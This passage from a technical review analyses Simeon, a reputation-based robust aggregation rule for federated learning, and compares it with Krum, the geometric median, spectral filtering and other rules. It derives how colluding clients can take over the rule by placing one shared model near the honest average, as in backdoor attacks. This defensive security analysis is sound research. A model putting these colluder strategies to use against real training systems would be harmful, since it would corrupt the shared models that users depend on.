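The mean-matching example from the 2013 report by Rezvani and colleagues is a good test because it has only one parameter, so every step is easy to follow. Seven honest sensors average 19.90 degrees, two colluders report 13.20 and 13.56, and the third colluder reports the skewed average, 18.4546.

As in Credibility Propagation, the equal starting variances keep the third colluder from dominating the estimate in the first pass, and the estimate rises from the plain average to 19.42. The planted value is now almost a degree from the estimate, so its weight in the next pass is below $10^{-25}$, too small to affect the result.

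But the estimate happens to be 0.03 degrees from the reading of honest sensor 6, which reported 19.4494. That sensor's variance is now 0.0008, compared with 0.04 for the next closest sensor, and h falls to 0.008. The table shows what happens next. It includes two versions of the starting variance because the pseudocode divides the sum of the distances by n, while the text divides it by n − 1.

| Estimate | Starting variance 6.70 (division by n) | Starting variance 7.45 (division by n − 1) |
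|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 18.455 | 18.455 |
| After 1 reweighting | 19.421 | 19.378 |
| After 2 | 19.464 | 19.560 |
| After 3 | 19.450 | 19.611 |
| After 4 | 19.449 | 19.616 |
| Locked on | sensor 6 | sensor 2 |

Both results are much closer to the honest average than the reciprocal filter's 18.45, but not as close as the ordinary median, 19.67. Each result is a single sensor's reading, and a small difference in the starting variance determines which sensor is chosen.

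In a real program, the winning sensor's variance would also round to exactly zero at this point, and the next credibility calculation would divide zero by zero. The 2013 report suggested adding a small constant to each variance in the reciprocal formula to avoid this, but Simeon's description includes no such constant.

### Locking by chance and by design

As with the reciprocal filter, locking by chance becomes very unlikely when each source supplies many numbers. If the errors in different parameters are independent and normal, the mean squared errors of equally good clients typically differ by a fraction of $\sqrt{2/m}$, where $m$ is the number of parameters. That is 141% for one parameter, 4.5% for a thousand and 0.14% for a million. Errors in a real network are correlated, which reduces the effective number of parameters, but only a very large reduction would matter.

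The loop also corrects small imbalances. With ten equally good clients and many parameters, each pass shrinks a small excess of weight to about a ninth of its size. If one client held more than about 85% of the total weight, the loop would move towards that client instead of back to equal weights. For the reciprocal filter, the threshold is 80%.

The equal starting variances protect the first estimate, but not the second, from a deliberately placed model. They give a model that matches the first estimate only a small advantage. From then on every client has its own variance, so a model that matches the second estimate has a variance of zero and gets all the weight. An attacker who knows the rule can work out the second estimate in advance.

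In the ten-sensor example, with division by n, the third colluder would have to report about 19.60 instead of 18.45, and the loop would then lock on 19.60. This gains the attacker little, since one honest sensor reported an even lower value. But the two extreme colluders were only about 6.5 degrees away from the honest readings. Model parameters have no natural range, so colluding clients could report values much further from the honest ones.

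Suppose instead that seven honest clients submit values close to 0 and two colluders submit −D. The common starting variance and the distances both grow with D², so D cancels out of the first credibilities. Each extreme colluder therefore keeps about 15% of an honest client's weight, however large D is. This puts the second estimate at about −0.042D, and a third colluder that submits this value makes the loop converge to it. The error is about a fifth of the one from plain averaging, which would give about −0.2D. But the attacker can choose any D, so three colluders among ten clients can cause an arbitrarily large error.

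The attacker doesn't have to see the honest models. If D is a thousand times the honest spread, every honest model lies about 42 spreads from the second estimate. The attacker can train a normal model on its own data, shift it by −0.042D, and land about one spread from that estimate, which is still close enough for the loop to lock onto the shifted model. The attacker does need to know how many clients are taking part.

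None of the five attacks that Malecki and colleagues tested places a model this way. A server could stop the version with a huge D by rejecting models too far from the previous global model. Malecki and colleagues mention this comparison as a conventional way to detect a colluding majority, but Simeon doesn't include it. Even with that check, a colluder could match the second estimate with a smaller D, though it would have to predict the honest models more accurately and could do less harm.

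### What the preprint leaves open

The preprint doesn't link to any code, so anyone reproducing Simeon has to choose between several interpretations of its description, and some of these choices affect security.

The order of the steps matters most. In the prose, the server computes credibilities from the equal starting variances, but it then measures each client's distance from the same plain average again and recomputes the credibilities before forming a new estimate. It never uses the first set of credibilities. With the ten temperatures, the planted reading then has a variance of 0.0000000016 and the estimate stays at 18.4546, so the mean-matching attack works if a programmer follows the prose literally. Credibility Propagation has the safe order (credibilities, then estimate, then variances), so the procedure given earlier follows it.

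The pseudocode has a different error. It has separate branches for the first pass and later passes, but which one runs depends on the training round number instead of the pass number. In the first training round, the server would therefore recompute the plain average with equal variances on every pass. The final step would then weight all clients equally, so the round would end in an unprotected average that one client could move anywhere.

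The exponent is also ambiguous, because the preprint prints the credibility formula twice in one line, first with the mean squared distance and then with the sum over all parameters. For a model with a million parameters, the sum is a million times the mean. With the sum, a client whose variance is 0.01% higher than another's would get about $e^{-50}$ of its weight, and the filter would in effect pick the closest model. Malecki and colleagues almost certainly intended the mean, since the credibility formula in Credibility Propagation uses it.

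It is less clear what happens after the first training round. They call the method reputation-based, but the word doesn't settle whether the server remembers anything about a client. They sometimes use "reputation vector" for the estimate itself, an older usage that Rezvani and colleagues had called confusing. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Carried weights.** The pseudocode seems to start each later round by averaging the new models with the last credibility weights from the round before. There is no equal-variance step. If those weights happened to be equal, the colluders in the temperature example would win with the original attack, at 18.4546. And if the loop ever locked on one client, that client would start the next round with all the weight and keep it.
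- **The previous global model.** The prose measures distances from an estimate labelled with the previous round's number. Taken literally, a client could return the model it received without training it, and its distance would be exactly zero. The filter would select it and training would stop.
- **A fresh start.** The server could repeat the plain average and the equal variances in every round. This keeps the protection against the original mean-matching attack, but then Simeon has no memory at all.

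The first possibility has a precedent in a streaming version of Credibility Propagation, for sensor readings that arrive continuously. It occasionally re-estimates the variances, using the old ones as starting values. Rezvani and colleagues found that starting from the old values made the loop converge faster.

Their streaming version also has a rule for newcomers, which Simeon lacks. It leaves a new sensor's readings out of the estimate for a trial period, records how far those readings are from the estimate, and only then gives the sensor a variance. In Simeon, if 20 clients have weights from the last round and ten more join, the server has 30 models but only 20 weights. Malecki and colleagues ran exactly this case in their sybil test, so their program must have handled it somehow, but they don't say how. A high starting weight would reward an attacker for registering new identities. A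 starting weight of zero would affect only the first pass, since the server scores every model after that.

Later methods specify how to handle reputation at the start. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) gives each new identity a reputation of 0.5 and relies on established participants having earned more. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) weights the models in a neighbourhood equally in the first rounds, then gradually phases in reputation.

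Finally, Simeon has no equivalent of the test that removed suspected colluders in both sensor reports. There may be a good reason for this, since the test would transfer badly. With 720 readings, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level flags a sensor when its errors depart from the normal distribution by about 5 percentage points at some value. With a million parameters, that threshold falls to about 0.14 points. Honest clients' deviations that mix layers of different scale would almost certainly exceed it, so the server would probably flag everyone.

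## Which arbitrary behaviour the filter stops and which it lets through

Malecki and colleagues make three claims about Simeon's robustness but don't prove a theorem. They argue that clients whose models differ from the majority consensus get very small weights, and that attackers whose models also differ from each other get small weights even if they outnumber the honest clients. They also write that the method can be defeated only if a majority of clients collude and send very similar skewed models. The simplified weight formula, in which a client's weight is proportional to $e^{-v_i/(2h)}$, shows that the first two claims hold for attackers whose models are far from the honest ones, but that the third is wrong.

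The calculations below do not appear in the preprint. They assume the safe order of steps and simplify by placing every honest model at the same distance s (the honest spread) from the honest average, in unrelated directions. Distances are root mean squares over all parameters, so a client's variance is its squared distance from the estimate.

### Distant outliers

Suppose that 19 of 20 clients send nearly the same model and the last one sends a model at a much larger distance D. The plain average lies D/20 from the honest models and 19D/20 from the outlier. The mean of the 20 squared distances is 0.0475D², which every client gets as its starting variance. Leaving out the factor that all clients share, the first credibilities are

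$$\text{honest: } e^{-0.0025/0.095} \approx 0.974, \qquad \text{outlier: } e^{-0.9025/0.095} \approx 0.00007.$$

D cancels out, so the attacker gains nothing by sending larger values. After one pass, the outlier has about four millionths of the total weight, so the estimate is 0.000004D from the honest average instead of 0.05D. In the second pass, the outlier's weight is practically zero for any D. With ten clients, the outlier's first credibility is higher (0.011), but the second pass still removes it.

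The outlier regains a little influence in the final average because that average uses $1/v_i$ as the weight. At D = 10s, it moves the result by about 0.005s, compared with 0.5s under plain averaging.

The filter also stops a scattered majority of attackers. If 12 of 20 clients send unrelated models, each 10s from the honest average, their combined weight falls from 60% to 40% after one pass and to less than 0.1% after two. Their deviations largely cancel out in the plain average, so the loop starts much closer to the honest models than to any of the attackers' models. The guarantees for Krum and the median don't cover a majority of attackers. The example of the two halves, where no rule could tell which side was honest, differs because each half sent a single value.

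The same reasoning covers random noise and faulty hardware if the corrupted model ends up far from the honest ones. Whether the filter removes a client that reverses its update depends on the size of honest updates. If the average honest update has size U, the reversed one lies 2U from the honest average, on top of the client's normal deviation. Early in training, U is large and the filter removes the client. Later, when U has shrunk to s/2, the client's variance is only twice the normal value, and it keeps half of an honest client's weight in the final average.

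### A group that sends one model

Now suppose that a group with a share a of the clients sends identical copies of one model at distance D from the honest average, in a direction unrelated to the honest deviations. If the group holds a total weight W, the variances are

$$v_{\text{honest}} = s^2 + W^2D^2, \qquad v_{\text{group}} = (1-W)^2D^2.$$

The group has an advantage because of the s² term. Honest models differ from one another, so each has a variance of s² even when the estimate is perfect, whereas copies of one model can all have zero variance at once.

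The table shows the group's total weight inside the loop, starting from its share of the clients.

| Share of clients | Distance D | Start | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10s | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 40% | s | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 10% | s | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.3s | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1 |

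The first row matches Malecki and colleagues' prediction that a large minority with a clearly different model loses almost all its influence. The second row contradicts their claim that only a majority can win. There, 40% of the clients receive all the weight by submitting a model no further from the honest average than an honest client's. The previous section's attack, in which three of ten colluders placed a model on the second estimate, was also an exception, but it required the attackers to predict the loop's path. Here they only need to agree on a model that close to the honest average.

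The group gains weight in the first pass if its variance is below the honest clients' variance, which works out to

$$D < \frac{s}{\sqrt{1-2a}}.$$

The limit is 1.12s for a group with 10% of the clients and 2.24s for a group with 40%. It goes to infinity as the share approaches one half, so a group with half the clients gains weight at any distance, and only this part of the majority claim holds.

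A group that gains weight in the first pass doesn't always take over. At D = s, the group needs about 30% of the clients to end up with all the weight. At D = 2s, a group with 40% of the clients settles at 45% of the weight in the loop and gets 49% in the final average. This moves the result by almost one honest spread, which is more than under plain averaging. At D = 3s, the same group's final weight is only about 8%.

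In the third row, a 10% group gets little more than its share of the weight, but it can gain more by moving closer to the honest clients. At 0.3s, it has all the weight after about a dozen passes and moves the result by 0.3s. Under plain averaging, it would have moved the result by 0.03s.

Rejecting exact duplicates wouldn't solve the problem, because the 40% group at distance s still gets 94% of the weight in the final average if it adds independent noise of size 0.3s to each copy. Comparing each model with the previous global model, the conventional check that Malecki and colleagues mention, wouldn't solve it either, because the group's model has moved about as far from the previous global model as an honest one has.

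### Small shifts in many parameters

*A Little Is Enough* shows experimentally whether a shift of one honest spread does damage. Its attackers move every parameter in a coordinated direction by z standard deviations of the honest values for that parameter. In the terms used above, they are an identical group at D = zs.

One of its experiments shifted every worker's model, with no defence in place, to find out how large z has to be. The same shift reaches the server when a filter gives all the weight to a colluding group.

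| Shift z | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

A single small shift would be harmless, but these attackers repeat it in every round, and the errors add up. Harder tasks suffer more.

The attackers choose z to suit a median-type rule. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, they need only two honest values beyond their own for theirs to become the median. In a normal distribution, about 4% of values are more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is two workers in 50, so they set z = 1.75. The same choice works against Simeon in the identical-group model, where a group of 48% of the workers at 1.75s receives all the weight.

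The attackers don't have to see the honest models either. Each corrupted worker first trains normally, and the attackers use the mean and standard deviation of their own models to estimate those of all the workers' models.

Plain averaging lost the least accuracy in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, with 20% of the workers corrupted and z = 1. It lost 28% of its accuracy, compared with 45% for a trimmed mean, 52% for Bulyan and 66% for Krum. Averaging dilutes the shift to 0.2 standard deviations, whereas Krum may adopt a shifted model in full. The experiments predate Simeon, but the identical-group model can be used to predict how it would do. A 20% group at D = s settles at 25% of the weight in the loop and gets 32% in the final average, so the shift is 0.32 standard deviations. Simeon would therefore probably do somewhat worse than plain averaging and better than Krum.

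The prediction for the backdoor version is much worse. In this attack, 12 of 51 workers train a hidden behaviour into a model, clamp each parameter to within 0.2 standard deviations of their estimated mean, and all submit the result. Even with the error in that estimate, the model lies only about 0.4s from the honest average. By the formulas above, the group would hold over 70% of Simeon's weight after two passes and practically all of it after three. In the tests, the model trained with plain averaging misclassified only 7.3% of the CIFAR-10 images that carried the trigger, while the one trained with Krum misclassified 95.1%. Simeon should end up near Krum's figure, because the attackers' model would receive almost all the weight.

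### Large shifts in a few parameters

An attacker can also concentrate the same total distance in a single parameter, as in the attack from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that motivated Bulyan. With $d$ parameters, moving one of them by $s\sqrt{d}$ adds only $s^2$ to the client's variance. In the earlier example, with a million parameters and a spread of 0.01, the shift is 10.

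Malecki and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Krum, and argue that Simeon avoids it because "using the variance rather than the Euclidean distance" makes it more sensitive to divergences between models. But Simeon would give exactly the same result if it used squared Euclidean distances throughout. A client's variance is its squared Euclidean distance divided by d, which is the same for every client and cancels out of the weights because it appears in both $v_i$ and h.

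Simeon compares each model with a common estimate, whereas Krum compares models with one another. This difference affects which clients count as central, but it doesn't make a large change in one parameter easier to detect.

Suppose one of 20 clients trains normally and then adds 10 to a single parameter, which doubles the client's variance. The client keeps about 61% of an honest client's weight inside the loop and 50% in the final average, so the averaged parameter moves by about 0.26, or 26 times the spread among honest clients. The coordinate-wise median would stay within the range of the honest clients' values for that parameter.

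Collusion makes this worse because the identical-group calculation depends only on the total distance. A group with 40% of the clients could copy the honest average, add 10 to one parameter, and take over as in the second row of the first table. The final model would then contain the full shift of 10. The attacker would need to choose a parameter that affects the model's output, since many weights in a large network have little effect on their own.

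### Honest clients with unusual data

The weight formula has no term for intent, so it also penalises honest clients with unusual data, such as the Welsh speaker's phone. If that phone's model is twice the normal distance from the estimate, its weight in the final average is a quarter of a typical client's. At three times the normal distance, its weight is a ninth.

Honest clients can lose most of their weight even when several of them have similar data. Suppose a fifth of the clients share an unusual kind of data, so that their models scatter normally around a centre 3s from that of the majority. Their combined weight falls from 20% to about 8% after one pass and 1% after two, and the final average gives them 2.5%. If only those clients hold examples of some class, the global model will learn it poorly or not at all. By contrast, the colluding 40% at distance s receive all the weight. Simeon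 gives more weight for closeness and agreement, which attackers can produce more easily than honest clients with diverse data can.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* that even if a server removes exactly the right clients, the remaining data may contain too few examples of some labels. Weighting the remaining clients equally then neglects those labels. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, all existing robust methods use equal weights, but Simeon and the two reweighting methods described next do not. Unequal weights help only if they favour the clients that hold the underrepresented labels, and Simeon's favour the clients nearest the centre.

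### The geometric median

A close relative of Simeon's loop does have a proof. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use repeated reweighting to compute the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the submitted models. If client k starts with weight $\alpha_k$ and sends the model $w_k$, its weight at the current estimate z is

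$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\max(\nu, \lVert z - w_k \rVert)}.$$

The server averages the models with these weights, recomputes the distances, and repeats. In practice three to five passes were enough. This is Laureti and colleagues' filter with β = 1/2, except for the added small constant ν, set to one millionth in the experiments. The constant keeps the weight finite when the estimate equals a submitted model, which prevents the filter from getting stuck there as the older one did.

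Since the weight is one over the distance, each client pulls on the estimate with the same strength however far away it is. Attackers gain nothing from a huge D, and a group of close copies can't gain strength from pass to pass as it does in Simeon. If the attackers hold a share a < 1/2 of the starting weight, the exact geometric median $\hat z$ satisfies

$$\lVert \hat z - z \rVert \le \frac{2(1-a)}{1-2a}\,\max_{k\ \text{honest}} \lVert w_k - z \rVert$$

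for any point z. Taking z to be the honest average and a = 0.3, the result is at most 3.5 times as far from that average as the most remote honest model. Simeon has no bound of this kind, because three colluders among ten can cause an arbitrarily large error.

In the simplified setting, the geometric median of the honest clients and a group of identical clients can be solved for exactly. The group moves the median by at most $s\,r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r = a/(1-a)$. The next table compares the three rules.

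| Group | Shift under plain averaging | Under Simeon | Under the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% at 10s | 4.0s | 0.07s | 0.89s |
| 40% at s | 0.40s | 1.0s | 0.89s |
| 10% at s | 0.10s | 0.12s | 0.11s |
| 10% at 0.3s | 0.03s | 0.30s | 0.11s |

Simeon is clearly better against the distant group, which gives some support to Malecki and colleagues' case for it. But attackers choose their distance. Across these four cases, the 40% group at its most damaging distance does slightly more damage under Simeon than under the geometric median, and the 10% group does nearly three times as much.

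The bound above limits the error of one aggregation. To prove that training as a whole converges, Pillutla and colleagues also assume that all clients draw from the same data distribution, that the task is a least-squares fit on fixed features, and that enough clients take part in each round to make a corrupted majority unlikely. In an example with a quarter of the clients corrupted and 3.3 million rounds, this last condition requires about 700 clients per round. The theorem doesn't cover a deep network trained on non-IID data. In their tests with corrupted training data, the geometric median improved on plain averaging for a linear model but performed about the same for two neural networks.

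They also exclude fully Byzantine clients, because their server uses secure aggregation and can't read individual models, so each client must compute its own weight honestly. Simeon's server reads every model, so it can compute the weights itself, and the one-round bound then holds whatever the attackers send.

*FedReFT* (2025), a federated fine-tuning method, still uses the geometric median. It justifies this choice with the classical version of the algorithm, which converges only if the estimate never coincides with a submitted model.

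The geometric median shares Simeon's weakness in single parameters because it also relies on Euclidean distance. With a million parameters and a spread of 0.01, the 0.89s in the table could be a shift of 8.9 in one parameter.

### Judging each parameter separately

Fu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting*, address that weakness by scoring every parameter of every model before they score the models. For each parameter, the server does the following:

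1. It sorts the clients' values and plots them against their rank.
2. It fits a straight line using medians of the slopes between pairs of points, so that a few extreme values can't tilt it much.
3. It measures each value's vertical distance from the line (its residual) and divides this by a multiple of the median residual.
4. It gives the value a confidence of 1 if the scaled residual is small and a lower confidence as the residual grows.
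5. If the confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.01, it sets the confidence to zero and replaces the value with the one on the line.

The method fits a line through the clients' ranked values. Because this line rises from the lowest value to the highest, an honest client's value at either end can still lie on it. The method therefore tolerates more ordinary variation than a rule that measures distance from the centre.

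The server then multiplies each of a model's confidences by the standard deviation of all clients' confidences for that parameter, and adds up the results to get the model's weight. Parameters on which clients disagree therefore count for more. Fu and colleagues included the multiplication because, with a simple sum, an attacker who trains honestly and then sets 10% of the parameters to enormous values would keep about 90% of its confidence. Under this scheme, the shift of 10 in the earlier example would not reach the average, because step 5 would replace the value.

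Fu and colleagues include a theoretical analysis, but they describe their method of adding up confidences as heuristic. In their experiments, its advantage over the coordinate-wise median was clearest on handwritten digits, where each of 100 clients held images of only two digits. The median had relatively low accuracy there even without attackers, and they attribute this to the median discarding most of the submitted information. The new method and the median differed little in two other tests. With four of ten clients relabelling cats as dogs in CIFAR-10, the new method reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the median and 82.1% for plain averaging. With two such clients, the median was slightly better (87.2% against 86.7%). When four of ten clients reversed every label in a set of book reviews, plain averaging fell to 9.8%, while the new method and the median both stayed above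 91%.

A coordinated shift of one standard deviation would probably get past this method too, since each shifted value looks normal when judged alone. A filter could detect the attackers by checking parameters together, because all the attackers shift the same combination.

### Spectral filtering

Spectral filtering looks for such shared directions. Suppose honest models have a million parameters that vary independently with a spread of s. Along any fixed direction in parameter space, these models vary by only about s, but their Euclidean distance from the average is 1,000 times s because small deviations in a million directions add up. A group of identical models with a root-mean-square deviation of s per parameter is also 1,000 times s from the average, but all of that distance lies in one direction. Simeon uses only each model's total distance, so it assigns the same variance in both cases.

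The standard algorithm is also a form of iterative filtering, with a score that depends on direction. It computes the mean and covariance of the submitted models and finds the direction in which they vary most. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, it returns the mean. Otherwise it reduces each model's weight according to how far it lies from the mean in that direction, and starts again.

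The pattern is easy to find only if there are many clients. A server with 20 clients has only 20 points, too few to measure the variance in a million directions, so every honest client appears to have a direction of its own. In the simplified picture, a group of c identical models at distance s produces about c(1 − a) times as much variance in its direction as an honest client produces in its own. Two colluders among 20 therefore produce only about 1.8 times as much variance as an honest client, while 100 among 1,000 produce about 90 times as much.

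In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied several estimators of this type to federated learning and proved error bounds for them. They assume that all honest clients draw independent examples from the same distribution, that the gradient's variance is bounded in every direction, and that the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum). The table gives the squared error of the trained model for n clients with b examples each, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The breakdown point is the share of attackers at which the error can grow without limit.

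| Rule | Squared error | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | ad/b + d²/(nb) | 1/2 |
| Filtering | a/b + d²/(nb) | 1/2 |
| Filtering after bucketing | a/b + d/(nb) | not determined |
| Best possible for any rule | a/b + d/(nb) | 1/2 |

The first term is the damage that attackers can do. For the median, it grows with the number of parameters, d, because attackers can shift every parameter a little. It also grows with d for the trimmed mean and the geometric median, but not for filtering.

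The second term remains even without attackers, and for a large network it is so large that plain filtering barely improves the bound. With 1,000 clients, a million parameters and a 10% share of attackers, the median's two terms are 100,000/b and a billion/b. Filtering reduces the first to 0.1/b but leaves the second unchanged, so the two bounds are practically equal. With bucketing, the server puts the clients into random groups, averages the models in each group, and filters the averages. This reduces the second term to 1,000/b. However, one attacker contaminates its whole group's average, and Zhu and colleagues have not determined what share of attackers this version can withstand.

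These guarantees require information that Simeon does not need, because the filter's threshold depends on the share of attackers and on the variance among honest clients. In the version they analyse, computation also grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which makes it infeasible for a model with a million parameters. They note that faster solvers could bring the computation close to that of the median.

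The assumption of a single data distribution matters most for clients with unusual data. If a fifth of the phones belong to Welsh speakers, their models will differ from the others in a shared direction, which is the pattern the filter removes.

### A bound for clients with different data

Parsa and colleagues do allow honest clients to have different data, in a method they call FedLAW. It treats the clients' weights as something to learn along with the model. If $f_i(\theta)$ is client i's loss under the model θ, the server looks for

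$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \sum_i w_i f_i(\theta), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,\quad 0 \le w_i \le t,$$

with at most k of the weights above zero. In each round the clients send gradients, and the server forms a trial model from them. The clients return their losses and gradients for that trial model. The server then raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with the combined direction, lowers those of clients with high losses, and projects the result back onto the allowed weights. This takes two exchanges per round instead of one.

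The cap t prevents the filter from locking onto one client, since no client can hold more than t of the weight. With 20 clients, six of them Byzantine, and the tightest possible settings (k = 14 and t = 1/14), the six together could hold at most 43% of the weight. The cap matters because clients report their own losses, and an attacker can claim a loss of zero.

The theorem requires at least 2f + 2 clients when f are Byzantine. It also limits how much the honest clients' gradients and losses may differ, and assumes that no attacker's gradient is longer than the longest honest one. Parsa and colleagues say the server can enforce this last condition by shortening any gradient above a fixed length. That guarantees the condition only if the fixed length is no greater than the length of the longest honest gradient, which the server doesn't know.

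Under these conditions, the expected result lies within a stated distance of the average honest gradient with high probability. This error bound has separate terms for differences in the clients' data, variation between clients and the random choice of training examples. The bound is loose. For 20 clients and six attackers, the term for variation between clients is alone about 7.4 times the theorem's limit on how far an honest client's gradient typically differs from its expected value. The theorem guarantees that the result points in roughly the right direction only when the true gradient is longer than the whole error bound. Like Krum's condition, this one gets harder to meet late in training.

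## How Simeon and later rules compare in experiments

The weight formula predicts that Simeon removes distant models well but handles close groups of colluders badly. Malecki and colleagues tested the first prediction much more thoroughly than the second.

All their experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for measuring accuracy. The network has three VGG blocks (standard stacks of filtering layers) with 32, 64 and 128 channels. In most tests, two, four or six of the 20 clients are Byzantine, and training lasts 250 rounds. The comparison methods are federated averaging, Krum, Bulyan and the coordinate-wise median.

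The server runs Krum with f, the assumed number of attackers, set to the true number, and does the same for Bulyan where possible. With 20 clients, Bulyan can allow for at most four attackers, so its guarantee doesn't cover the runs with six. Malecki and colleagues also ran both rules with f set too low.

The computer-science bibliography DBLP lists the Simeon paper by Malecki and colleagues only as a 2021 preprint. Searches by title, author and method found no peer-reviewed version, public code or independent test. Unless the searches missed an independent test, the paper's own experiments are the only direct evidence about Simeon.

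### Noise and collusion

In the first test, each Byzantine client trains normally and then adds independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to every parameter. Federated averaging never did better than guessing. Averaging two noisy models with 18 clean ones leaves noise with a standard deviation of √2/20 ≈ 0.07 in every parameter, and six noisy models out of 20 leave 0.12. A typical weight in the middle layers of such a network starts at around 0.05, so the noise is larger than the weights.

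Training went well under all four robust rules, although Bulyan did worse when the server assumed too few attackers. Simeon usually gave no weight to the noisy clients, which are scattered outliers that the formula handles easily. No experiment tested the more surprising prediction, that Simeon also withstands a scattered majority, because honest clients were always in the majority.

In the collusion test, the attackers agree beforehand on 100 parameters and on a random amount to add to each, again with a standard deviation of 1. Every client, honest or not, trains on the full training set. All five rules, including federated averaging, withstood this attack, so the test can't show that any of them is better. Malecki and colleagues attribute this result to the small number of altered parameters.

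The attack also suits Simeon for a less obvious reason. The colluders each train their own model before adding the agreed shift, so their models differ from one another as much as honest ones do. If they hold a share W of the weight and the shift has size D, the variances are

$$v_{\text{honest}} = s^2 + W^2D^2, \qquad v_{\text{group}} = s^2 + (1-W)^2D^2.$$

The group's variance is higher whenever W is below one half, whatever D is. A group with 30% of the clients and a shift of D = s would end up with about 23% of the final weight. If the same group sent identical copies of one model at that distance, it would be at the threshold for taking all the weight. So colluders who only add a common shift do need a majority, as claimed, but the test did not include identical copies, which are just as easy to send.

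### The red-car backdoor

The backdoor test is the most important of the four for Simeon, because it's the one where the established robust rules fail. The attackers mix pictures of red cars, labelled as frogs, into their training data. Each then submits

$$M_{\text{sent}} = M_{\text{global}} + \gamma\,(M_{\text{backdoor}} - M_{\text{global}}).$$

To replace the global model outright, f attackers among n clients would scale their updates by γ = n/f, which is 10 for two attackers and 3.3 for six. When Malecki and colleagues tried this, every robust rule excluded the malicious models, so they lowered γ to 0.33, which shrinks the malicious update to a third of its length.

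The attackers make six training passes per round and the honest clients make two. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, reports that malicious clients often need so much extra training time that a server could catch them by setting a deadline.

Malecki and colleagues measured the backdoor on 8,168 images, which they made from 1,021 photographs of red cars by flipping them and changing the brightness and saturation. In a control run with federated averaging and no attackers, the model reached 85% accuracy and classified 9.6% of these images as frogs, so only a higher rate is evidence of a backdoor.

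Krum was clearly vulnerable with two, four and six attackers. Bulyan was vulnerable with more attackers, and did slightly better when f was underestimated, because it then averaged more models and diluted the malicious ones. The median's misclassification rate rose slowly. Federated averaging did unexpectedly well, and Simeon's misclassification rate showed no upward trend. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no final rates in the text, so it is hard to say how much better Simeon did than federated averaging.

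In a further test with two attackers, γ rose steadily from 0 to 0.66 over the first 150 rounds. Krum's misclassification rate peaked at 38% in round 81, when γ was 0.36, and ended at 10%, about the same as in the clean control. Krum selected the malicious models while they were close to the honest ones, then excluded them as they moved away. The other rules showed no sign of a backdoor. By round 70, with γ at 0.30, the two attackers together had less than 1% of Simeon's final weight.

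| Test | Federated averaging | Krum | Bulyan | Median | Simeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | fails | holds | holds, worse if f is too low | holds | holds |
| Collusion on 100 parameters | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Backdoor, γ = 0.33 | little affected | fails | fails with more attackers | somewhat affected | holds |
| Backdoor, γ rising to 0.66 | holds | fails for a time | holds | holds | holds |

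Simeon is the only rule that passed every test. Its lead depends on two tests. Averaging failed under noise, and the other three rules either failed or weakened under the fixed backdoor.

The two attackers' combined 1% of the weight is 0.5% each, while each of the 18 honest clients has 5.5%, or 11 times as much. The final weights are proportional to one over the variance, so the attackers were at least √11 ≈ 3.3 times as far from the estimate as a typical honest client. Simeon works well at that distance. The formula predicts that it fails against the backdoor attack in *A Little Is Enough*, where the attackers clamp their shared model to within about 0.4 times the honest clients' spread from the average. Malecki and colleagues cite that paper but didn't run its attack.

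Krum should also have rejected models 3.3 spreads away, so the attackers must have been closer in Krum's run. This is possible because each rule trains its own global model. Once a rule has let the backdoor in, the attackers have little left to change, so their updates shrink and their models stay near the starting model. Malecki and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing effect of this kind in Krum. The reverse effect may have helped Simeon, because keeping the backdoor out early would have left the attackers with more to change each round and made them easier to detect.

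The rising-γ test also helps clarify Simeon's starting estimate, which one reading of the description takes to be the previous global model. Malecki and colleagues write that the two attackers begin by sending honest updates, but at γ = 0 the attack formula returns the global model unchanged. If Simeon measured distances from that model, the attackers would have had a distance of zero and taken all the weight. Malecki and colleagues report instead that at low γ the malicious models got roughly the same weight as the others, so their program almost certainly used a different starting estimate.

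### Repeats, client data and rivals

Malecki and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Plain averaging fails so completely under noise that the result is clear without them, but they might be needed to confirm the gap between Simeon and plain averaging in the backdoor test.

Outside the collusion test, the clients hold equally sized, non-overlapping shares of the training data. The preprint doesn't mention giving some clients different classes from others, so it contains no evidence about cases like the Welsh speaker's phone, whose honest model the formula would penalise.

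None of the attacks adapts to Simeon. The rising-γ schedule comes closest because it covers many strengths, but Malecki and colleagues fixed it in advance, so the attackers don't adjust γ according to the weight they receive. A single schedule with two attackers isn't enough to support the conclusion that scaling can't make Simeon give malicious models high weights.

Malecki and colleagues didn't include the reciprocal filter, the affine filter or the geometric median in their comparison, so their results can't show whether the credibility formula improves on older ways of reweighting clients. Any of these might have passed the same four tests.

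### The geometric median in newer tests

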